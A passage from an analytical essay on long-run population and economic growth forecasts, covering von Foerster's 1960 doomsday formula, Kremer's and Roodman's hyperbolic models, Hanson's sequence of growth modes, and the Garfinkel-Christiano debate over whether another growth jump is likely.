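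The article's practical proposal, a "peoplo-stat", seems more earnest. This control mechanism would hold the population constant, which in 1960 would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The forecast was also conditional. According to the article's subtitle, population will approach infinity if it grows as it has grown for two thousand years.

### Thirty good years

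Demographers were unimpressed by the forecast. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote two years after publication that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But the forecast did well for three decades. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), which reprints an article by MacEachern, says that actual population diverged from the formula around 1993, a year for which the formula gives about 5.5 billion people.

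After that, the formula went wrong very quickly. It gives more than 25 billion people for 2020 and about 480 billion for July 2026. In that month, dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* gave the United Nations estimate as about 8.3 billion. The US Census Bureau's figure, in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026), was 8.2 billion. The formula gives some 62 trillion people for the day before doomsday, which would leave each person about two square metres of land.

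The thirty good years make the formula look better than it was, because the trend behind it had broken almost at once. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the picture was right at exactly the moment it stopped being right, according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The growth rate of world population reached its highest level ever, a little over 2 percent a year, in the early 1960s. The formula required a rate of only about 1.5 percent in 1960, rising to 2.9 percent by 1993. The real population therefore ran ahead of the curve at first, and the curve took years to catch up. Comparing the forecast with the number of people would have shown no problem until the 1990s, but checking the growth rate would have revealed it much earlier.

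One early objection was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This limit is a floor on generation time, like the ones in Ord's analysis. It rules out an infinite population but barely constrains the rest of the forecast, because the fitted curve's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, when the population would already be about 120 billion. The forecast failed because births fell long before any biological limit applied.

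Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to go on feeding people for at least three more generations, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". The food supply did keep up, which many of their contemporaries had not expected. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. That is roughly the cut they asked for, and it happened without the "peoplo-stat" they proposed for controlling population.

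### More people, more ideas

Coalitions against nature are a vague mechanism, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a much more precise one. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) traces its ingredients to Simon Kuznets and Thomas Malthus. Kuznets thought that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. Malthus thought that when food becomes more plentiful, population grows until people are back at subsistence.

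A simple version takes only a few lines. Let output be

Y = A × N^α

where A is the level of technology and N is the number of people. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less. Output per person is then A × N^(α−1). If population always adjusts to keep this at subsistence, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 1/(1−α) percent more people. With α at two-thirds, that is 3 percent.

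Now suppose that every person has the same small chance of a useful idea, so that technology grows at a rate gN, where g is a constant. Population must then grow at a rate of gN/(1−α). Multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = kN², with k = g/(1−α)

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. More people produce more ideas, which support more people, who produce ideas faster still.

Kremer tested a model of this kind on population estimates going back a million years. In the two versions Roodman cites, Kremer estimated B at 1.03 and 1.22, using data that stop in 1960 for the second. Von Foerster's exponent of 1.01 came from a different argument and a much shorter record, so the agreement is fairly impressive, although both use some of the same guesses about ancient populations.

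The loop requires people to produce ideas, and those ideas to lead to more people by raising the output of food and other goods. The second link has broken, because people began to have fewer children instead of more as their countries grew richer. Roodman gives worldwide fertility as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, and dpa-AFX puts it at about 2.2 now. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

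Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute think world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report. They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. No current forecast shows the growth rate rising again.

In Kremer's model, this break turns the hyperbola into an exponential rather than causing a collapse, because technology grows at the constant rate gN if N stops rising. World output has roughly followed that course. Its doubling time shortened, with interruptions, until about 1960 and then stopped shortening. The most recent doubling took from 2000 to 2019. Extra output went into machines, schooling and higher incomes, all of which make workers more productive, but the number of people who could have ideas no longer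 grew in proportion to output. On this account, a slowdown in births prevented both the demographic and the economic singularity.

But the simple model is incomplete. World population has more than doubled since 1960, so technology should now be improving more than twice as fast as it did then, but it isn't. The usual fix is to assume that ideas get harder to find, so keeping technology growing at a constant rate takes a steadily growing number of researchers. With that change, the theory can account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. It also implies that growth will slow as population levels off, unless the additional researchers come from another source.

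### Yakovenko's two curves

Yakovenko revisited von Foerster's question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, using a plot that avoids a weakness of earlier studies. The usual graph shows population against the number of years left until the singularity, both on logarithmic scales, so the analyst has to choose the date of the singularity before drawing it. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three dates gave decent fits with slightly different exponents. Yakovenko instead plots 1/N against the calendar year. If population is growing hyperbolically with B = 1, the graph is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the date of the singularity.

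From 10,000 to 3000 BCE he finds no hyperbola at all. Growth was close to exponential, and population took about 2,800 years to increase 2.7-fold. From then until about 1700 the growth rate rose slowly, and the data fit the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. While N is small the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once N is large the second term takes over and growth is nearly hyperbolic. This curve has its singularity in the year 3130.

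Yakovenko estimates that the speed of population growth quadrupled around 1693. The same equation fits the data from 1700 to 2000 only with new constants, which move the singularity to 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in direct proportion to population over those three centuries.

This finding confirms von Foerster's date but undermines his claim that it was robust. According to the 1960 article, Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence available in her time. Yakovenko's fit to the data up to her time puts the singularity eleven centuries later than von Foerster's date. The near-term date came from a change in the curve that nobody could have predicted from the earlier part of it. Researchers still dispute whether the long record is better described as one hyperbola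 or as several separate growth modes, not least because the ancient figures are so poor.

After 2000, the plot of 1/N bends away from the straight line and does not reach zero. Yakovenko describes the bend with a formula from quantum physics that replaces the singularity with a peak. The formula predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, then a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The prediction already looks doubtful. The current United Nations estimate is slightly above the supposed maximum, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are a little lower. The steep fall also follows from his choice of a symmetrical formula, which makes population fall as fast as it rose. His justification is that the time in which population grows 2.7-fold can't become much shorter than a human life. But that limit would only stop growth from accelerating, as a minimum design time did for Solomonoff's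 machines. A peak requires births to fall, and the equation has no term for births. Yakovenko accepts that the decline might start a decade or two later without affecting his main findings. That seems fair for the end of the hyperbolic phase, which is in the data, but the forecast for 2062 has much less evidence to support it.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the hyperbola to gross world product in a paper he wrote in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026. The paper is the most careful statistical treatment of the idea and has the most startling result.

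Roodman calls his approach an outside view. He sets aside the details of the present and asks what growth to expect based on the whole record since 10,000 BCE. An economist who looks at those details would expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, since population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up with rich ones.

He also has a theoretical reason for taking acceleration seriously. Standard growth models produce steady growth because the modeller assumes that some input, usually technology, grows at a steady rate regardless of output. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either decays or explodes. In one of his simulations, starting three of the inputs at 0.03117 leads to an explosion around the year 1800, while starting them at 0.03107 leads to permanent decline. Even if returns to research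 fall, output also supports more people and more capital, and the combined effect can still be acceleration.

His statistical model has a single variable, gross world product, Y. In each short interval of time, dt, it changes by

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + a random shock

The first term represents the reinvestment of output, with the same feedback exponent B as before. The second allows for steady depreciation when δ is negative. The shocks get larger as the economy grows, and they have lasting effects because a plague or a lucky invention changes the level from which all later growth starts. Kremer's method treated each deviation as a separate error, whereas Roodman's lets shocks accumulate, so the model yields a range of possible histories, including some in which the wheel is invented a thousand years earlier or not at all.

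In his preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles every time the world economy becomes about 3.5 times as large. Starting from actual 2019 output, half of the simulations have output reaching infinity by 2047, a date with a standard error of 8 years. The probability that output never reaches infinity is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

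That last figure measures the uncertainty only if the model's equation is correct and will stay correct. The date also depends on which data are used. Including estimates back to a million BCE gives 2041, and adding annual figures after 1950 to that longer series gives 2060. As a robustness check, Roodman also ran the model with the preferred series cut off in 2000, which put the median explosion in 2031. Nineteen more years of data moved the median sixteen years later, to 2047, so the predicted singularity was still 28 years away in 2019, compared with 31 years away in 2000.

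The model seems to fit well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but the errors follow a pattern. Growth in the nineteenth century was surprisingly high, and since 1960 each observation has fallen at a lower percentile of its predicted range than the one before.

Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person per year for 10,000 BCE, and the estimates he uses for 1500 put it at only $566, while population grew enormously between those dates. Most of the record of gross world product therefore mainly reflects population, so it can't count as a second, independent success for the hyperbola. When Roodman fits the model to income per person alone, it does badly, and the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. Fitted to population alone, the model gives a median explosion year of 2175.

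### The growth that should already be here

A common objection to Roodman's forecast is that his model overestimates current growth. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without considering how fast it has grown recently. On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years left before the singularity). With B at 0.55 and 28 years left, the world economy should have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It had actually grown by an average of about 3.7 percent a year since 2000, partly because poorer countries were catching up. Growth in the frontier economies, which have to rely on new technology, has been closer to 2 percent.

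The gap greatly changes the date because the early doublings of the growth rate take the longest. If growth starts at 3.7 percent and B stays the same, the singularity moves from 2047 to about 2068. If it starts at 2 percent, the singularity moves to about 2110. Neither date is a better forecast in any deep sense, since both keep the equation and correct only its starting point. But someone who accepts the equation and looks at current growth rates should expect the singularity considerably later than 2047.

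Roodman acknowledges the poor fit since 1960 and doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He names three things the model leaves out. The equation allows instant reinvestment, but real economies advance in steps that take time. People would change how much they save and invest if growth became extreme. The Earth also has a limited flow of usable energy. When he adds a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy starts to grow explosively and then crashes to zero.

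He therefore reads the infinity as a warning that the system is unstable. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. This claim is much weaker than "explosion in 2047" and easier to defend, but it loses most of what made the forecast striking, because it gives little indication of whether to expect a boom or a collapse.

He also replies to those who think the steady growth of the past two centuries settles the matter, arguing that it might be a temporary departure from the accelerating trend. The rival theory, a repaired version of Kremer's, holds that population growth sets the pace of technology, so growth in American income per person should have slowed. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year throughout. This is a gap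 in the rival theory, but perhaps not enough to reject it. Americans use ideas from the whole world, and a rising share of people have gone into research, which can make up for slower population growth for a time.

### A good fit and a missing mechanism

Roodman's preferred series spans twelve thousand years but has only 36 observations, and the oldest are little better than guesses. For nearly all of that period, extra output led to extra people. The hyperbola's fit is decent evidence that feedback was strong under those conditions, but weak evidence about a world in which extra output no longer leads to extra people. A forecaster who relies on the fit needs a reason to think that the old feedback has survived or will return.

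Different feedbacks can also produce the same curve. Von Foerster derived his equation from coalitions, Kremer derived his from ideas, and Yakovenko derives much the same equation from a loop in which people extract fossil fuels and the fuels support more people. In all three, the growth rate rises in proportion to population, so the population record alone can't distinguish them. They have different implications for what could restart the acceleration. If cheap fossil energy was the main cause, more researchers would not be enough to restart it.

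If ideas were the main cause, AI could in principle restore the missing link. Output would pay for computers to run AI systems that do research, and the resulting ideas would raise output. This loop would resemble the old one, with AI workers in place of additional people. That possibility is the best argument for taking the long-run record seriously despite the past sixty years.

But it also means that Roodman's model can't show when such AI will arrive, though forecasters have been tempted to use it that way. Their argument is that growth will reach 30 percent a year in the 2040s and only AI could produce such growth, so transformative AI is due by then. That date depends on the assumption that the loop has been running all along. If the loop stopped around 1960 and AI is what would restart it, forecasters need evidence about AI to date the restart.

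The value of B wouldn't carry over either. Its historical value depended on how much food it took to raise a child, how long the child took to grow up and how often an adult had a useful idea. For AI workers, it would depend on the price of chips and electricity, the months it takes to train a model and the returns to research at today's frontier. The new feedback loop could be much stronger than the old one, or too weak to accelerate growth.

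## Economic history as a sequence of growth modes

One can describe the long record of world output as a hyperbola, or as a few long periods of steady growth with a jump in the growth rate between them. If the second description is right, breaks in trend have already repeated. The repetition premise needs this kind of evidence, and a fitted hyperbola can't provide it.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000) makes the clearest case for viewing economic history as a sequence of growth modes. It divides the last two million years into three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. Hanson then asks whether another such jump could happen.

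### Three modes in two million years

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong. For most of history DeLong had to work out production from population, because income per person stayed close to subsistence. Hanson therefore measures output by the number of people the world economy could support at subsistence level.

His simplest model adds several exponentials together. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years, and a new economy of 1 unit doubles every 15 years. At first the new economy makes almost no difference to total growth. After 150 years it has 1,024 units and the old one has 1,122. Sixty years later it makes up more than nine-tenths of the total. The world economy's growth has accelerated enormously, even though neither part has changed its own growth rate.

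The sum needs four exponentials to fit the data well, and Hanson finds one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, hard to match to any historical era. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry. He prefers a model with three exponentials, which combines two modes x and y using the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, and the weight on y is y^a/(x^a + y^a). When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. A larger a makes the new mode take over more suddenly, and an a close to 0 makes the takeover very slow. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, and he explains this by saying that the two competed for the same land and labour. He estimates that a was only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that these two helped each other,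 since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

| Growth mode | Doubling time (three-mode model) | Speed-up | Doubling time (sum of four) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 230,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 860 years | 267 times |
| Unexplained | – | – | 58 years | 15 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 15 years | 3.9 times |

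By Hanson's measure, the average error is 1.7 percent for the three-mode model and 1.8 percent for the sum of four. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only three. His models should therefore fit better even if history has no modes in it.

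Hanson kept both models in the final version of December 2000. In the abstract, he describes growth modes that each multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

### How the fit has held up

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials gives 35-fold growth, while the three-mode model, which he prefers, gives only 22-fold. The three-mode model's estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, is almost exactly right, but its date for industry's takeover, about 2060, is forty years later than in the fit to the full data. Hanson concludes that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

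This is a good result for the models, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that they can project a jump that has already begun. A test of the repetition premise would have to start before the jump.

Hanson's figures allow a rough test of this kind of forecast. A forecaster in 1700 who knew about the hunting and farming modes might have assumed that the next change would resemble the last one. Output doubled every 909 years under farming, 246 times faster than under hunting. Another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of 3.7 years, fairly close to Hanson's figure of 6.3 years for industry. But if farming lasted 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, the new mode would take over around the year 3200, more than a thousand years later than it did.

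World output has grown more slowly since 2000 than the three-mode model implies. Under the model, output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and a 15-year doubling time implies 2.4-fold growth, but Roodman notes that it doubled. The model also implies that growth sped up throughout this period, which didn't happen.

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. That figure is the doubling time that growth would approach if the fitted curve continued for centuries, which matters for the forecast of the next mode. In the three-mode model, 2020 is only the halfway point of the change from farming to industry. With the parameter a at only 0.094, industry's weight in the average doesn't reach 90 percent until about 2230.

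Hanson has some independent evidence for a fast-growing sector inside a slow economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world product took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every ten years. He thinks this weakly suggests that networks of scientific specialists drove the industrial mode. He also points out that fast-growing sectors are common and nearly always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, but that very rarely one raises the whole economy's growth rate to its own.

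### A mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that the number of times output doubles during a mode and the factor by which growth then speeds up each vary randomly around a fixed value. He uses past modes as his sample and, because there are so few, adds an earlier one, the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years for 550 million years, or 16 times, and human output under hunting then grew about 150 times faster.

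Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision depends on the choice of model. The same procedure applied to the sum of four exponentials, which fits almost equally well, gives anything from about three weeks to four years.

Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode has changed several times. He announced the work in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the May 2000 version, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. By December he had changed this to "could see" and "roughly two weeks or less", in a passage that Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*. The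 December abstract says that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) posted to a mailing list, puts the doubling time at 7 to 16 days and the new mode's arrival within about seventy years.

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that past transitions sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, and that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years instead gives nine days to five and a half weeks, which roughly matches his range. The factor of 60, however, is itself 900 years divided by 15, so the article seems to mix the two models. Doubling in three months would still be extremely fast for a world economy, but the error shows how easily the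 headline figure can shift by a factor of three.

The dates are less well supported. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both years had passed when Hanson published them. He got future dates by using the growth of brains instead, whose 16 doublings point to 2072, or by counting only the growth of the industrial part of the economy while it dominates, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the 2008 article he writes that by the human record "we seem already overdue".

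The two missed dates weaken the claim that modes last for a similar number of doublings, which was the only basis for dating the next one, though they can't refute a forecast that allows for random variation. The industrial mode has now gone through at least ten doublings, more than either of the earlier human modes. The only forecast date that hasn't passed, about 2075, is based on the size of animal brains, which Hanson admits isn't directly comparable with world product.

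If a new mode came, there might be little warning. In the 2004 essay, Hanson describes a transition as gradual as the industrial one, in which world growth would be 6 percent in 2040 and 8 percent in 2042, then 14, 50, 150 and 500 percent in the following four years. On this view, steady growth today is no evidence against a jump in twenty years.

Hanson also has a reason to expect a jump that is independent of his curve fitting. Most innovations improve one small part of the economy, so even a spectacular one barely affects the total. Labour is different because it receives around two-thirds of all income. If machines could do almost everything people do, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build them, and in simple growth models the economy could then double in a month or less. Finney wondered how this fits with another of Hanson's essays, which argues that the world economy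 takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer. The question is reasonable, although a machine that replaces workers might spread differently from one that workers have to learn to use.

### From one more mode to infinitely many

Roodman observes that Hanson's reasoning can be extended beyond the next mode. If speed-ups keep coming after a similar number of doublings, the series of revolutions ends in a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

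A simple version starts with today's doubling time of about 15 years. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and is 100 times faster than the one before. The table begins at the end of the industrial mode.

| Mode after industry | Doubling time | Length of mode | Output at its end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 55 days | 1.5 years | about 1,000 |
| 2nd | 13 hours | 5.5 days | about 1 million |
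| 3rd | 8 minutes | 1.3 hours | about 1 billion |
| 4th | 5 seconds | 47 seconds | about 1 trillion |

If the first new mode lasts 1.5 years and each later mode lasts a hundredth as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.01), or about 1.52 years, and output is infinite at the end. Nearly all of that time is spent in the first new mode, and all the modes after the third together take less than a minute.

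This is the repetition premise in its purest form. It is also very close to a hyperbola, except that the acceleration comes in bursts. The growth rate rises 100-fold whenever output rises 1,024-fold, which corresponds to a feedback exponent B of about 0.66. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* summarizes DeLong's data with a smooth curve whose exponent is between 0.5 and 0.75, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is in the same range. If extended indefinitely, both the smooth and the stepped curves reach infinite output in finite time.

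The cascade ends at a finite date because each mode is shorter than the last by a constant factor. Even if growth only doubled in speed each time, instead of speeding up 100-fold, the new modes would last 75 years, 37.5 years and so on, and would all be over after 150 years. But this requires that the speed-ups not shrink, and in the four-exponential model they do. They are 267, 15 and 3.9, each roughly the square root of the one before. If that pattern continued, the next speed-ups would be 2, 1.4 and 1.2. There would still be infinitely many breaks in trend, but the doubling time would never fall below about four years.

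Hanson would object that the 58-year term isn't a real growth mode, and he may well be right. But the data don't settle how to extend the series. Two models can fit the same 54 numbers almost equally well, yet one leads to a singularity within two years of the next jump and the other to growth that levels off below 20 percent a year.

Hanson thinks it "quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series" of ever faster growth modes, but more reasonable to wonder whether a world that has already seen several will see one more. He expects physical limits to end the sequence within a few decades of the next mode. Critics who attack him for predicting endless singularities therefore misstate his view. But the historical pattern he relies on for one more mode supports the mode after it equally well, so he needs a separate argument for why the sequence would stop. The argument he gives is based on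 physics rather than the historical record.

### Are there really two transitions?

The evidence for Hanson's pattern consists of two jumps in human output, plus a third from brains to humans if the growth of brains counts. In the 2004 essay and the 2008 article, he adds a fifth, earlier mode, the expansion of the universe. This makes the list look longer, but he also remarks that the universe has barely completed one doubling. The modes then last about 1, 16, 9, 7.5 and at least 10 doublings, which show little regularity. The four quantities on the list are the distance between galaxies, the size of the largest brains, human numbers and economic output, and they have little in common beyond being chosen to tell a story of acceleration.

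Hindsight affects the human eras too. Hanson leaves out language, fire, writing, cities, printing and electricity because none of them clearly changed the long-run growth rate. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires accurate growth rates, which nobody has for most of the record. Roodman mentions a different division by François Meyer, who in 1947 identified four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Two of those fall in the middle of Hanson's farming mode.

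The hunting era is the weakest part of Hanson's series. It has just two estimates from before 10,000 BC: ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million people some time around 750,000 BC. With the four million or so people alive at the start of farming, that makes three points for nearly all of human history. They lie close to one exponential, but three points can't show that growth was steady in between. The size of the jump in growth rate from hunting to farming also depends on the starting date. If the same ten thousand people had lived 200,000 years ago, output would have doubled every 22,000 years during the hunting era, and the jump to farming would have been about 24-fold instead of 246-fold. A 24-fold jump from industry's growth rate would bring a doubling time of three months.

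Hanson's account of prehistory doesn't allow for a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which many archaeologists used to believe in. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he welcomes newer evidence that modern behaviour emerged gradually. Hunters in South Africa used stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already contained objects typical of much later farming villages.

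The disappearance of a rival revolution helps Hanson's case. He also counts farming's early and deep roots in his favour, since he now expects the change from hunting to farming to have been about as smooth as the change to industry. In the 2000 fit, the transition to farming was sharp and the one to industry was gradual. But a gradual beginning for farming also fits a smooth acceleration with no modes, so this evidence doesn't favour Hanson's modes over the hyperbola.

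### Why would there be another mode?

A forecaster could rely on fewer past transitions if there were a good theory of what causes them. Roodman's main complaint about Hanson's model is that it lacks such a theory. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that the new economy behind each revolution was already growing two million years ago but was too small to notice. An industrial economy that doubles every 15 years would have had to start from a fraction of one person's output with about 40,000 zeros after the decimal point.

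Hanson suggests that each growth mode needs a minimum scale. Farming may have required a certain density of hunters, and industry a certain number of farmers. Alternatively, he suggests that people in every economy keep trying faster ways of growing, and a bigger economy allows more attempts. Both ideas plausibly explain why industry didn't begin in 5000 BC, but neither implies that a mode faster than industry exists, or that it would be about 150 times faster rather than twice as fast.

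Economists have built many models of the Industrial Revolution in which the economy switches from one way of producing to another, for example from farming to manufacturing. Roodman describes most of these models as having two such regimes. They can explain one jump, but they have no third regime for the economy to move to afterward. Someone who wants to predict another jump has to add a third regime to the model, and the reason for adding it will come from knowledge of a particular technology.

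Karnofsky grants much of this. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. His own case for explosive growth relies mainly on economic models in which AI takes over research and production. He would consider that case somewhat weaker but basically intact if history turned out to be a series of modes rather than a smooth acceleration.

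### Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman

The most detailed debate about growth modes and smooth acceleration took place in the comments on a forum post. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating since farming began. The data for ancient times are extremely poor. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700, the estimate of B was between about −0.2 and 0.5, so exponential growth (B = 0) fitted acceptably.

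Garfinkel leans towards a "phase transition", in which the Industrial Revolution removed some barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop. Most prominent economic historians seem to hold a view of this kind. Industry began in Britain even though China had something like thirty times as many people and comparable technology, which is odd if population size drove invention. Societies before 1800 also got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and coal removed that limit. Institutions alone can hold growth down for decades, as the contrast between North and South Korea shows.

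This gives Hanson only partial support. Garfinkel calls Hanson's series of exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thinks growth in the earlier eras was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. On that view, the jump to industry was real, but there may be no steady growth rate for the farming era to compare it with, and so no meaningful speed-up factor to apply to the next jump.

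Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration. Christiano argued that a three-exponential model should fit better than a hyperbola even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable parameters, so a better fit is not enough to support it. When Christiano simulated smooth growth with random shocks, two unrelated curves joined together often matched the results well, even though the simulated process had no break. People take the modes seriously largely because of a folk belief in two great revolutions, which rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Christiano added that growth has clearly accelerated continuously since 1500, the only period with fairly good data, and that three exponentials fit this period very badly.

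Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same, especially as it spread unevenly from country to country. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes also sped up population growth, and this increase may have had little to do with any long-run trend.

They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways industrial societies differ from farming ones, including energy, transport, education, law and organized research. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because seven separate causes would normally change at different times and produce a smooth curve. Garfinkel replied that historians can know the changes came together without knowing why. That seems right as a point about evidence, but without knowing why they came together, we can't say whether similar changes are likely to coincide again.

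Christiano's argument that growth accelerated during the farming era depends heavily on a doubtful estimate of the population in the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at that same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased 13,000-fold by the year 0. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated, contrary to Hanson's model of farming as one steady mode. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1700, the implied earlier increase is about 100-fold, which is quite believable, and Hanson's model could be right about farming. Christiano accepted that the ancient data may be bad enough to allow this.

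Christiano also agreed that a sudden change from hunting to farming makes sense in principle. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and if the second amount increases faster, it will eventually make up most of the total. This is the mechanism in Hanson's sum of exponentials. But Christiano doubted whether the Industrial Revolution had a similarly simple explanation.

Although Roodman had fitted a hyperbola, he considered it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. When he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, the level of output in 1820 was surprising under that model, with a probability of about 10 percent. He put significant weight on all the episodes being in the past, but he denied that accepting episodes makes a singularity much less likely, because Hanson's reasoning can be extended to a cascade of them. He also knew of no simple differential equation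 whose solutions accelerate in episodes. Garfinkel had pointed to formal models with phase transitions, but those explain one transition and give no rule for a series.

### The odds of one more jump

The growth rate has jumped twice, and Garfinkel thought that someone who knew nothing else should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. Garfinkel thought this chance was lower than the one a hyperbola gives, but certainly not low.

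Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a similar answer. If something has happened in s out of n trials, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Two growth modes have ended, and a faster one followed both times, so the chance that a faster mode will follow industry is 3/4. The chance of at least two more is 3/4 × 4/5, or 60 percent. The chance of at least k more is 3/(k + 3), which is 50 percent for three and 23 percent for ten. Even on these generous terms, one more jump is much more likely than a long series. The calculation contains no dates, so it can't support the claim that each jump comes sooner after the last.

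Estimating when the next jump will come requires a different kind of trial. Christiano treats acceleration as random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so the natural trial is one doubling of output. Output has doubled about 27 times since two million BC, and two of those doublings brought a new growth mode. The same rule then gives a 10 percent chance of a jump during the next doubling and a 40 percent chance over the next five. Five doublings would take about a century at the recent pace. If each calendar year is a trial instead, the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 7,000 for the next century, because there have been only two jumps in two million years.

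Doublings seem the better choice, since a year in which almost nothing changes offers few chances for a revolution. But that judgement assumes something about what causes growth modes, and this assumption affects the answer more than the two transitions do.

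## Milestones and innovation cycles said to arrive ever faster

The growth modes of economic history include no mechanism to make each jump arrive sooner than the last, but a model of city growth does. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) argue that a growing city needs major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals. Other writers have looked for the same pattern over billions of years by listing turning points in the history of life and measuring the gaps between them.

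### Cities on a deadline

Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes within the same country. If N is a city's population and Y is something the city produces or uses, their data roughly fit

Y = Y₀N^β

where Y₀ is a constant. For new patents in 331 American urban areas, the exponent β was 1.27, so a city with twice the population had about 2.4 times as many patents. Wages (1.12) and serious crimes (1.16) also rose faster than population. Petrol stations had an exponent of only 0.77, because larger cities need fewer of them per person.

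The growth equation is a budget. Supplying one resident costs R a year, and adding a new one costs E. If the city spends all its resources on these two things, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

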